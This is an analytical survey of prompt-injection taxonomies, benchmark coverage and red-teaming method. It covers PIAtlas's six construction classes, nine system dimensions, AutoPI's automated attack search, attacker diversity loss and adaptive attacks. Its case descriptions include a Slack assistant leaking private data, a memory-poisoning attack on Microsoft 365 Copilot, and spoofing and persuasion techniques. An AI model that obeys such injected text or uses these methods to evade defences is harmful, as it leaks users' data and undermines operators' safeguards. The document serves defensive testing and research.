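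The index entries are a bad unit for measuring coverage, however. The generative half has 20 entries but only 13 distinct attack types, because many types violate more than one property. Prompt injection appears under four headings, so a team that ran one prompt injection could claim to have covered a fifth of the entries. Model poisoning, by contrast, has three code numbers, one for each heading it falls under. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where this index begins, so anyone who copies code numbers from it should check them. Every indirect prompt injection has the same number, so a team can't use the index to choose among them.

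MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) sorts attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to Damianakis and Psounis, who used the August 2026 release, the techniques mix several axes, including delivery, goal and life-cycle stage. This mix makes ATLAS awkward for sampling from separate classes but suitable for studying attacks with several steps.

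ATLAS also contains case studies, including one on how a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant leak private data and one on how a web page could take lasting control of an agent called OpenClaw. A defence team could use them to see what happens after the injection succeeds and where else the team might stop the attack. But the named actors in both cases were security companies, so the case studies show that the attacks are possible but give little evidence of how often criminals use them.

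OWASP publishes short lists of the most important risks, including a Top 10 for language-model applications and a separate list for agents. Prompt injection has been first in every edition of the Top 10 since 2023, including the one from August 2026. A development team can learn from the ranking that it can't ignore prompt injection, but the list helps much less with choosing attacks, because the entire subject is one item out of ten. That item mainly distinguishes injections by how they are delivered, how they spread and how they are encoded. Damianakis and Psounis found that it doesn't mention three of their own six classes: social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion.

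### PIAtlas: sorting by construction alone

Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the injected text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They describe a model as making six decisions when it handles an instruction: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks the instruction against others it has received, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its answer. They offer this as a simplified account of the model's behaviour, not its internal workings. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and they define one attack class for each part.

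| Class | What the attacker changes | Defences aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | Training the model to rank instructions by source |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text appears to come from | Marking off untrusted text from trusted text |
| Obfuscation | How easily a checker can read the text | Decoding text before checking it |
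| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority | Training against persuasion, and checking authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The role or world in which the model acts | Training the model to behave the same way in any role |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal | Checking the answer |

A text belongs to every class whose test it passes. Annotators first decode anything hidden, because they can't apply the other tests to text they can't read. They check for instruction manipulation last. Every injection contains some instruction, so one that passes no other test goes in that class. Annotators usually decide difficult cases by which part of the text the attacker changed. For example, claiming in ordinary prose to be an administrator is social engineering, but formatting text to look like the system's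 own message is structural spoofing.

The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms. Damianakis and Psounis would add a seventh class only if it worked in a way that no existing class covers, could not be redescribed as a technique of an existing class, appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and was the target of a distinct kind of defence. They would merge two classes if models turned out to make both decisions at once.

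Taxonomies that classify attacks by their wording deliberately leave out how the text was delivered, what the attacker wanted to achieve and how the attacker found the text. They therefore give an injection planted in an agent's memory the same label as an identically worded injection in an email.

To test whether its six classes of attack construction were enough, PIAtlas collected the 1,488 categories of 44 earlier schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one of the six classes, and none required a seventh. This is good evidence that the classes cover the kinds of construction that researchers have already named. The other 709 categories, almost half, belonged to axes other than construction, so a team that relies on PIAtlas has to deal with them separately.

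A second test measured whether attacks with the same construction resemble each other. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to turn 4,663 attack texts into lists of numbers, instructing it to represent each text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic. A program then grouped similar texts without seeing the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, compared with 0.40 for sorting the texts by the collection they came from. But the habits of each collection's writers still affected the grouping more than construction did. Two texts from different collections that used exactly the same techniques landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

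Neither test shows whether a defence performs similarly against all attacks in a class, which is what a team most needs to know if it plans to test only a sample of them. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the same forged message may work on one model and fail on another.

### Nine dimensions: including the task and the system

Chang and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a text alone whether it is an injection, or what class of injection it is. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send a report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user only asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. Chang and colleagues therefore classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system's properties, such as which sources it trusts and whether it has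 a memory.

The taxonomy includes a dimension only if it meets two criteria. The other dimensions must not already fully express the distinction, and a change of category must materially affect what a defence covers, including whether an existing defence can deal with the attack at all, what the defence has to observe, where it has to intervene and what it assumes. Nine dimensions meet both criteria, and each has two categories. The third column of the table lists the category that requires more of the attacker or the system.

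| Dimension | Simpler category | More demanding category | A defence that the difference affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted | Trusted | Limits on what untrusted text may influence |
| Fragmentation | One piece | Several pieces | Checking each input separately |
| Visibility | The user can see it | Hidden | Review by the user |
| Readability | Plain | Needs decoding or translation | Text detectors |
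| Condition | None | Acts only if something is true | Trial runs with a dummy task |
| Agent's state | No lasting change | Changes memory or settings | Removing the original text |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it | Restricting the agent to a plan |
| Effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or answers | Checking which tools the agent uses |
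| User's task | Disrupts it | Preserves it | Checking that the task got done |

Chang and colleagues illustrate the second criterion with an attack on the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A document contained instructions for the assistant to summarise it, as the user had asked, and then ask whether the summary had helped. If the user answered yes or no, the assistant stored a malicious rule that affected later conversations. A defence that limits the influence of untrusted documents can stop a one-off injection but may not stop this attack, because the assistant can retrieve the rule from its trusted memory in a later session. The defence's designers could reasonably claim protection against one-off attacks from untrusted sources, but claiming to stop prompt injection in general would obscure this limitation.

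The labels describe the attacker's intent. If an attack is not meant to disrupt the user's task but a weak model fails at the task anyway, the attack still counts as preserving the task. Otherwise, the same attack could change class depending on which model a team tested.

Some dimensions also follow from the threat model. A team can rule out attacks that change an assistant's memory or settings if the assistant keeps neither between sessions, and it can rule out attacks that use text hidden from users if users see everything the agent sees.

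### What makes an axis useful for scoping

With PIAtlas, a researcher can label any injection from its wording alone, without knowing anything about the target system, which makes it easy to compare large collections of attacks. The nine dimensions require more information, and the same text can get different labels in different products, but the labels are more useful for judging whether a given defence is likely to work.

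Chang and colleagues' rule is better for a team choosing attacks. Teams group attacks to avoid testing many that the defence would handle identically, so an axis that makes no difference to the defence only adds work. The rule is also practical, because a team can check whether each proposed distinction changes what its own defence observes, what it blocks or the assumptions it relies on. If nobody on the team can name a difference, the team can merge the categories.

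The rule is less strict than it looks, because almost any property probably matters to some defence. The language of an attack matters to a filter that processes only English, and its length matters to a detector that checks only the first few hundred words. Which properties qualify also depends on which defences people have invented so far. Damianakis and Psounis list a different kind of defence for each of their six classes, so construction (how the attacker builds the text) could arguably qualify as a tenth dimension with six categories. Three of the existing nine dimensions (fragmentation, readability and condition) already depend mainly on construction, but none of them shows whether the text uses, for example, persuasion or role-play.

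A team should therefore apply the rule to its own defence instead of to defences in general. A detector that reads incoming text depends heavily on wording, so a team testing one should cover all six classes of construction. The defence CaMeL separates planning from the processing of untrusted data, so an attack's wording should matter less. Its testers would learn more from varying whether an attack adds a forbidden action or only alters the content of an allowed one. They still need some variety in wording, because a language model processes the untrusted text, and the wording could lead it to return a false answer.

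### What common benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases that researchers use to compare systems. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to sort the attack templates (the wording of an attack, with a gap for the request) from thirteen public benchmarks into classes. They did the same for 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant and could adjust their attacks as they went. The table gives the percentage of templates in each class for four benchmarks that test agents, for all thirteen benchmarks together, and for the contest.

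| Collection | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
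| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

These four agent benchmarks each cover between two and four of the six classes, counting a class as covered if at least 5% of the benchmark's templates belong to it. None of the four contains any scenario framing. Many researchers evaluate defences on these benchmarks, but the scores do not measure how well a defence resists an attacker who gives the model a new role to play.

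The 5% rule is crude. AgentDyn gets credit for obfuscation for one template out of eleven, while a benchmark with 700 templates could contain thirty such attacks and get none. A benchmark's size is also a poor guide to its variety. The 2,000 templates in Agent Security Bench combine five wrappers with 400 tool names, so they contain very few distinct constructions.

The contestants in LLMail-Inject used obfuscation, social engineering and structural spoofing far more often than the benchmarks do. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that people who can adapt to a defence prefer the classes that benchmarks neglect. This is plausible because a contestant facing a text filter has reason to disguise the text. However, the comparison rests on one contest about email, and its sample over-represents submissions that got the assistant to send a message. The benchmarks also cover different tasks and were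 written by different people, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference. Scenario framing was even rarer in the contest than in the benchmarks, so adaptive attackers do not favour every neglected class.

Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks chosen for variety. Most of the attacks were visible, in one piece, readable and unconditional, and made no lasting change to the agent. Attacks with other properties came mainly from specialised benchmarks, such as StepJack, which splits each attack over several pieces of content, and Trojan Hippo, which plants instructions in memory that are triggered by a related request. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct attacks, but on most of the nine dimensions they reduce to four scenarios. It is one of the more varied collections when attacks are classified by how they are constructed, so its breadth depends on the axis used.

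### Combinations of properties

A set of benchmarks can include every category and still miss combinations of them. One benchmark might contain hidden attacks and another might contain attacks that change memory, while none contains a hidden attack that changes memory. A defence might handle each property alone but fail when an attack has both.

Nine dimensions with two categories each give 2^9 = 512 complete configurations, too many for most studies. Chang and colleagues count pairs instead. There are 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs of dimensions, and each pair has four possible combinations of categories, which makes 36 × 4 = 144 combinations. Pairwise coverage is the share of these 144 that occur in at least one test case.

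With only three dimensions, there are eight configurations and 12 pairwise combinations, and four test cases are enough to cover all 12:

| Case | Hidden | Conditional | Changes memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. The reduction in cases grows quickly as dimensions are added. For nine dimensions, six cases can be enough, provided that every combination is possible. The first case takes the simpler category in every dimension. Each dimension then takes its more demanding category in three of the other five cases, with a different set of three for each dimension. There are ten ways to choose three cases from five, which is enough for nine dimensions. Any two of these sets share at least one case, and each contains a case that the other lacks, so together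 with the first case they give all four combinations for every pair of dimensions.

Across the nine benchmarks, 19 of the 144 combinations never occurred, or about 13%. This low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because every attack covers 36 combinations by itself, so even a benchmark of identical attacks would cover 25%. Most of the gaps are among the 36 combinations that join two of the more demanding categories, where 15 were missing, compared with four of the other 108. Chang and colleagues also made a special allowance for encoded attacks, because anyone can easily encode an existing attack, so the benchmarks as published may cover less than the figure suggests. A study that uses only one of the benchmarks will usually cover much less.

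To test whether such gaps matter, they took 40 cases from AgentDojo and had a language model rewrite each attack to be conditional, related to the user's task and limited to changing content. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent and no added defence, none of the original attacks succeeded, but seven of the rewritten ones did. One rewritten attack succeeded against CaMeL and eight against MELON, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task. The effect was larger on the older GPT-4o mini, where the success rate without a defence rose from zero to 45%.

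These results are a good reason not to rely on the original cases, but they don't show which property made the difference, because the rewriting changed three at once and sometimes also changed the user's task and the test for success. Each defence also had only one run of 40 cases, so the gap between seven successes with no defence and eight with MELON could easily be chance.

Pairwise coverage is also a low standard because it can miss failures that need three or more properties together. In the example with three dimensions, no case is hidden, conditional and aimed at memory all at once. Nine dimensions have 84 sets of three, with eight combinations each, or 672 in total. A team that suspects a particular combination of three or four properties should test it directly. Six cases could reach full pairwise coverage, but they would be far too few to estimate a success rate.

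### Overlap, unknown attacks and uncertain labels

Real attacks often combine classes, which is a possible objection to taxonomies. In the thirteen benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, 38% of templates belonged to a single class, and the median template combined two classes and three techniques. They respond that classes describe parts of an attack, as chemical elements describe parts of a molecule. They also found the combinations manageable, since 77% of templates used one or two classes and none used more than five. Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning every attack one category from each dimension and treating the combination as its classification.

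If an attack that combines obfuscation with social engineering succeeds, the team doesn't know which class made it succeed. It can't easily find out from existing benchmarks, because obfuscation appeared without another class in only 4 of 252 cases. To separate the effects, the team could write the same request with each class alone and then with both.

Another objection is that taxonomies only list attacks people already know about. This is true of collections such as the ATLAS case studies. Damianakis and Psounis tried to avoid this by deriving their classes from an account of how models handle instructions, which could in principle include attacks nobody has tried. Their check against earlier schemes can't confirm this, because those schemes also describe known attacks. Damianakis and Psounis also require a new kind of attack to appear in three public sources before it becomes a class,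 which guarantees some delay.

Damianakis and Psounis accept that new attacks could refute their scheme, but its narrow scope makes it hard to refute. If a new attack works for a reason outside the six classes, someone can usually describe that reason as delivery and declare it out of scope. For example, an altered image that contains no readable instruction already falls outside PIAtlas. This is acceptable in a taxonomy of wording, but a defence team can't ignore an attack because it belongs on a different axis. Chang and colleagues claim less for their nine dimensions, which they don't think are complete. They suggest that later versions might add the medium of the attack, such as audio, or its spread from one agent to another.

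Labels can also be wrong. PIAtlas's first author labelled 300 templates without seeing the language model's labels. The two sets agreed on 97.7% of yes-or-no decisions about individual classes, but they gave exactly the same set of techniques to only 56% of templates. Since the human labels came from one person who had helped design the scheme, they don't show how well two outsiders would agree. When Damianakis and Psounis used these labels to correct their figures, the share of social engineering in the contest fell from 67% to 59%, but the main contrasts with the benchmarks remained.

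The nine dimensions require harder judgements, because an annotator has to decide what the user authorised. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a bill and the attacker asks it to send money to someone else. In their reference labels, the transfer is unrelated to the user's task, but a language model labelled it as related because both were payments. In another example, the attacker made an action depend on a sum having a particular answer, and supplied a sum with that answer. Chang and colleagues labelled this unconditional because the condition was certain to be met, but the language model labelled it conditional.

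A few such disagreements hardly affect a comparison between 69% and 5%, but they matter much more for pairwise coverage. A single case is enough to count a combination as tested, and if that case is mislabelled, the combination may not have been tested at all. A team that reports a rare combination as covered should read the cases behind it and report how many there are.

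## What is lost when a class of attack is left out

A study that leaves out a class of attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, but never weaker. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, write this as an inequality. Let R_c be the system's survival against the best attacker who may use only class c. A study that tests a set S of classes can at best find the lowest R_c in S, and

lowest R_c in S ≥ lowest R_c among all classes.

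Adding a class, like adding an attack, can't raise the minimum. The two sides are equal only if S includes the class against which the defence does worst, and researchers can't be sure it does without testing the classes they left out.

### Weak attacks and missing classes

The inequality assumes that researchers find the best attack in each class they test, which they rarely do. Let M_c be the survival they actually measure for class c. If they score the attacks correctly, M_c is at least as high as R_c, because the best attacker breaks at least as many cases as they did. The study overstates survival by the lowest M_c in S minus the lowest R_c among all classes. That difference is the sum of two gaps:

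- Weak-attack gap: lowest M_c in S − lowest R_c in S.
- Omission gap: lowest R_c in S − lowest R_c among all classes.

Neither gap can be negative. Damianakis and Psounis publish only the inequality, and the split is simple arithmetic added to it.

Suppose a team has ten test cases and there are three classes of attack. The team tests A and C but leaves out B.

| Class | Cases the best attacker breaks | True survival | Cases the team breaks | Measured survival |
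|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7 | 1, 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.6 | Not tested | None |
| C | 7, 8 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.9 |

The team reports a survival of 0.8, the lower of its two measurements. The true minimum over A and C is 0.7, so weak attacks account for 0.1 of the overstatement. The true minimum over all three classes is 0.6, so leaving out B accounts for another 0.1.

The team could close the omission gap by adding B. But if it finds only one of B's four breaks, it will measure 0.9 for B and still report 0.8. The omission gap is then zero and the weak-attack gap is 0.2, so adding B leaves the study's error unchanged.

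### Combining results case by case

The minimum is the survival against an attacker who must pick one class and use it on every case, a restriction few threat models impose. An attacker who can choose a different class for each case breaks cases 1 to 8, which leaves a survival of 0.2 rather than the minimum of 0.6.

The team can correct part of this error without running another attack, by scoring case by case as Carlini and colleagues recommend for images. Its three successes are on three different cases, so survival is at most 0.7, although neither class alone gives a figure below 0.8. With the best attacks in A and C, the combined survival would be 0.5. Counted this way, the team overstates survival by 0.5 (0.7 minus 0.2). Weak attacks account for 0.2 of that and the missing class for 0.3.

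The minimum can also completely hide the value of a class. If the team tested A and B thoroughly but left out C, the minimum would still be correct at 0.6, because survival is lowest against B. But the combined survival would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, because only C breaks cases 7 and 8. B breaks four cases but adds only three to a study that already covers A, because A also breaks case 3.

Readers can't work out such overlaps from a survival rate for each class. If the rates for A, B and C are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined survival rate could be anywhere from 0.1, if no two classes break the same case, to 0.6, if B breaks everything that A and C do. If a study publishes its results for every case, others can calculate the exact figure and update it with their own attacks.

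The combined figure assumes that the attacker knows which class will work on each case or has enough attempts to try them all. If the threat model allows only one attempt per case, 0.2 is too pessimistic.

### A general attacker may miss a class

An adaptive attacker with no restrictions may not find the class of attack a model is weakest against. As evidence, Damianakis and Psounis cite figures for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model withstood a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of tool-use scenarios, but withstood an attacker limited to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, in only 36%.

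They attribute both figures to Google DeepMind's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon, a later model. The report is 217 pages long, and thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that there was often no way to tell what its scores meant. The comparison is fair only if the two attackers had similar numbers of attempts, and the citation doesn't make clear whether they did.

If they did, this is a case of Gilmer and colleagues' hardness inversion, and 60% is at least 24 points too high. The figures are also weaker evidence about omission than Damianakis and Psounis suggest, because the general search didn't exclude turn injection. But a team that runs one general attack and assumes it covers every class may leave some out without knowing it.

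### AutoPI: a search through every technique

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, an automated red-teaming tool, to search each part of their PIAtlas taxonomy in turn. It uses three language models: the target, a generator that writes injections, and a judge that diagnoses failures. The search has three phases, which researchers can combine as they like:

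- Initialisation tries a fixed attack text, called a seed.
- Exploration asks the generator for one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques.
- Exploitation asks for new versions of an injection that failed, in the same style, using the judge's comments.

AutoPI needs no training and no access to the target's parameters, but it receives the user's task and, after each attempt, the agent's visible actions and whether the attack succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis call this deliberately permissive and say their results don't estimate the risk from real attackers.

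They tested three versions. The short sweep uses the seed and one injection per sub-technique, for up to 133 attempts. The full sweep adds three new variants of each failed injection, for up to 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. The third version doesn't use the taxonomy and only rewrites the seed, up to 600 times.

Damianakis and Psounis attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in 949 scenarios from AgentDojo and 41 from IPI Arena, the public release of a benchmark that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use. They attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model, in 97 scenarios from AgentDojo. For comparison, they also ran the seed alone and three other adaptive attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies by attacking a training target. Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo has a language model improve its injections without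 prior training, and it skips the hardest of AgentDojo's four suites.

Damianakis and Psounis gave each attacker the computing power of the full sweep, about 51 GPU-hours on AgentDojo, and counted any training against it. Comparing equal numbers of attempts would have been unfair, because one PIMiner attempt takes about 24 times as much computing power as one AutoPI attempt. This budget allowed PIMiner about 32 attempts per scenario and Climbing the Hill 41. AutoDojo used roughly three times that budget, so its success rate is an upper bound on what it would achieve within the budget.

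The table shows coverage, here the number of PIAtlas's 34 techniques found in at least one successful attack, next to success rates.

| Attacker | Techniques covered, AgentDojo, Qwen | Success on all AgentDojo, Qwen | Success on three suites, Qwen | Success on IPI Arena, Qwen | Haiku scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% | Not run | 4 of 97 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 81.7% | 39.0% | 5 of 97 |
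| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% | 96.9% | 36.6% | 5 of 97 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | Not run | 62.2% | Not run | 4 of 57 |
| AutoPI, short sweep | 26 | 24.4% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 5 of 97 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 42.9% | 73.6% | 34.1% | 6 of 97 |
| AutoPI, seed rewriting | 20 | 68.2% | 86.9% | 26.8% | 6 of 97 |

The equal-cost rule applies to the success rates against Qwen. The coverage figures and all the Haiku results come from longer runs, in which each attacker made as many attempts as time and money allowed. In these runs on AgentDojo, the three other attackers had more than an equal share of the budget and still covered fewer techniques than the full sweep.

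Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many AgentDojo scenarios as the full sweep but used ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successful injections contained a claim of authority. If a defence learned to catch such claims and the team tested it by replaying these injections unchanged, the defence would look almost perfect, but the team would learn very little about other kinds of attack.

Seed rewriting broke 68.2% of AgentDojo scenarios and the full sweep broke 42.9%. Combined case by case, they broke only 70.6%, because they mostly broke the same scenarios. On IPI Arena, seed rewriting broke 11 of the 41 scenarios, the sweep broke 14, and together they broke 16. A team that only wanted the survival rate of undefended Qwen on AgentDojo would have gained little from the sweep. The extra techniques are more useful to a team adding a defence, since the defence may block the techniques that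 work most often.

The results for Haiku are much weaker evidence. Damianakis and Psounis report a success rate 20% to 50% higher than the other adaptive attackers', but that is six broken scenarios against five or four, and the unaltered seed broke four. They also report 25% to 400% more classes covered, which is five classes against four, two and one. Those counts come from only four to six successes per attacker.

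### Circularity and other limits of the experiment

AutoPI generates its attacks from PIAtlas, which the comparison also uses to score them. Because AutoPI is built to cover the entries in PIAtlas, its high coverage might not reflect real variety. Damianakis and Psounis took several precautions against this.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful injection by its text, not by what AutoPI had intended to write. It labelled each one three times without knowing which attacker wrote it, and a label counted against Qwen if two of the three agreed. Among successful attacks from the sweep, 78% contained the technique that AutoPI had asked for. A team that asks a model for a role-play attack and records role-play as tested will therefore sometimes be wrong.

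They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, the full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. Much of the full sweep's original lead over PIMiner disappears. The lead is larger on scenarios that the seed didn't break, at 26.0 techniques against 20.8.

Damianakis and Psounis also compared the injections without using the taxonomy. They converted the injections into lists of numbers, as they had for PIAtlas, and measured how far apart these were. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's injections were about as spread out as the full sweep's with one conversion method and more spread out with the other. On scenarios that the seed didn't break, the full sweep's injections were more spread out with both methods. These checks suggest that some of AutoPI's variety is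 real, but they support a smaller advantage than 31 techniques against 22.

On IPI Arena, with eight successes per attacker, PIMiner's successful attacks contained 16.9 techniques and the full sweep's contained 8.8. The measure gives higher scores to attackers that combine techniques, and PIMiner puts about five into each injection while AutoPI puts in fewer than two. The generator also declined some of the IPI Arena goals, and scenarios that withstood the sweep received 378 attempts on average instead of 529.

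The search stops at the first success and tries most forms of obfuscation near the end, so it may miss techniques that would have worked. The full sweep produced no successful attack with 54 of the 132 sub-techniques. The search also uses one sub-technique at a time, although real attacks often combine them. The 8,646 possible pairs are too many to try on every scenario. The delivery channel is fixed, and one model served as both generator and judge throughout.

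Damianakis and Psounis mostly tested models without added defences, but they also replayed AutoPI's successful injections, once each, against three defences that control what an agent may do. Across 351 scenarios, 7.7% succeeded again against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. AutoPI didn't adapt to the defences, so these figures are weak evidence of how the defences would fare if it did.

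### What a coverage figure can hide

Coverage depends on how finely the taxonomy divides attacks. The full sweep covered all six PIAtlas classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques in the same run. Climbing the Hill also covered all six classes, but only 62% of the techniques and 29% of the sub-techniques. Reporting only class coverage would make the two attackers look equally broad.

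A class can also count as covered on very little evidence. Climbing the Hill got credit for covering scenario framing because of a single success, whereas the full sweep had 16.

When researchers count only classes with a successful attack, a low figure can mean that the defence resists the other classes or that the researchers barely tested them. The full sweep covered 31 techniques against Qwen and nine against Haiku, mainly because Haiku is harder to break. To tell the two explanations apart in a study of a defence, readers need to know which classes the researchers tried, how many attempts they made in each, and how many succeeded.

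A study that covers every class in one taxonomy can still miss properties that the taxonomy ignores, such as whether an attack takes place over several turns of conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Gemini 3 Pro failed against 18.1% of the single prompts but in 73.3% of the conversations. Amazon's Nova Micro showed the reverse pattern, failing against 64.9% of the single prompts and in 30.9% of the conversations. Testing thousands more single prompts would have made the single-prompt failure rates more precise, but it would not have revealed the rates for conversations.

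Part of the difference for Gemini may come from repetition. The conversations averaged nearly five prompts each, and five independent attempts, each with an 18.1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Attempts in one conversation aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

A set of single-turn prompts can also lack variety. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) reports that single-turn failures were concentrated in a few attack procedures. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on how many examples of those procedures a benchmark contains. Cisco recommends publishing a separate rate for each strategy, which would at least let readers see the mix of strategies.

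### Attackers that lose variety as they adapt

An attacker model may produce a narrower range of attacks as it trains. If the training method rewards only success, it does not encourage variety once one attack works. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing in three training runs. The attacker, the open model Qwen2.5-14B, wrote jailbreaks for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each of a run's 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice, with a reward only for success, and the defender then trained to refuse the successful attacks.

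To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and converted each attack into a list of numbers. It then divided the average distance between attacks on the same request by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means no change in diversity, and Tava set 0.75 in advance as the threshold for a clear loss.

After the last round, the values were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%. Meanwhile, the attacker's first-try success rate against the original defender had risen from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. An evaluator who tracked only the success rate would have seen the attacker improve steadily.

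The loss of diversity took time to appear. Diversity rose at first in two of the runs, in one to 1.66 times its starting level, and no run met Tava's criterion for a loss after four or eight rounds. The attacker also came to favour one strategy. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% near the end. In one run, however, four strategies each still had a substantial share.

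The size and cause of the effect are uncertain. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss fell to between 28% and 32%, and the confidence intervals extended above the 0.75 threshold. Tava also decided to stop after seeing recent results below the threshold, which may exaggerate the final loss. No run kept the defender fixed, so it is unclear whether training the two models together caused the narrowing.

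Damianakis and Psounis cite another example, OpenAI's GPT-Red, which settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against one defender. Some teams reward variety to prevent this, but a crude measure of variety is easy to satisfy. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the developers of a tool called RL-Hammer found that the tool met their variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A reward for new techniques, which a system called PIPETTE uses, is harder to cheat.

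Narrow attacks also make poor training data for a defence. PIPETTE ran two attack tools against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. PIPETTE then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

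The researchers partly attribute the gap to repeated techniques, but the collections also differed in other ways. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since there were only 40 tasks, chosen because the original model had failed on them. But Help Net Security reports that the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the researchers' four comparisons.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a smaller effect of the same kind, which He et al. found when they added attacks based largely on two templates to a model's training data. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in the output of tools, early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user pasted in. Training a defence on one class may weaken the model against neighbouring classes, so a team should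 test those classes before and after training.

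## How hard each attack must be pushed

A study can include every relevant class of attack and still overstate a defence's strength if the attacks are weak. Researchers reduce this risk by adapting each attack to the defence they are testing.

### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defence later changes, a fair test requires a new attack built for the changed version.

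Three other kinds of test can look similar. The examples in the table are for a filter that blocks text resembling instructions.

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | Replay a fixed list of known attacks | Send the filter injections from an old benchmark |
| Strong standard attack | Run a powerful general method with its usual settings | Have a program rewrite injections, using its published settings |
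| Tuned standard attack | Keep the method and adjust its settings | Give the same program more attempts |
| Adaptive attack | Work out why the defence stops existing attacks, and aim at that | Have the program look for requests that read as ordinary data |

A tuned attack is still a standard attack if researchers chose its settings on undefended models or older defences. Choosing the settings because of how the new defence works makes it a simple adaptive attack.

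An adaptive attack stops being adaptive when someone reuses it unchanged on a different defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that defenders commonly reused attacks that had broken earlier defences without considering how the attacks should change.

### Building an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, mostly for image classifiers, and described how they arrived at each attack. They began by reading each defence's paper and code for reasons it might fail. One defence combined several models, scored each possible label with four separate terms, and rejected inputs with unusual scores. Its designers had attacked all these parts at once, without success. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms strongly affected the answer. They targeted that term, made the scores resemble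 those of ordinary images, and cut the defence's accuracy to 1%.

The attacker also needs an objective, a number for the search to increase. A good objective rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Another defence had a separate detector for each label, and its designers tried to fool all the detectors at once. An altered image only has to pass the detector for the label it receives, so their objective included unnecessary conditions. With a corrected objective, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

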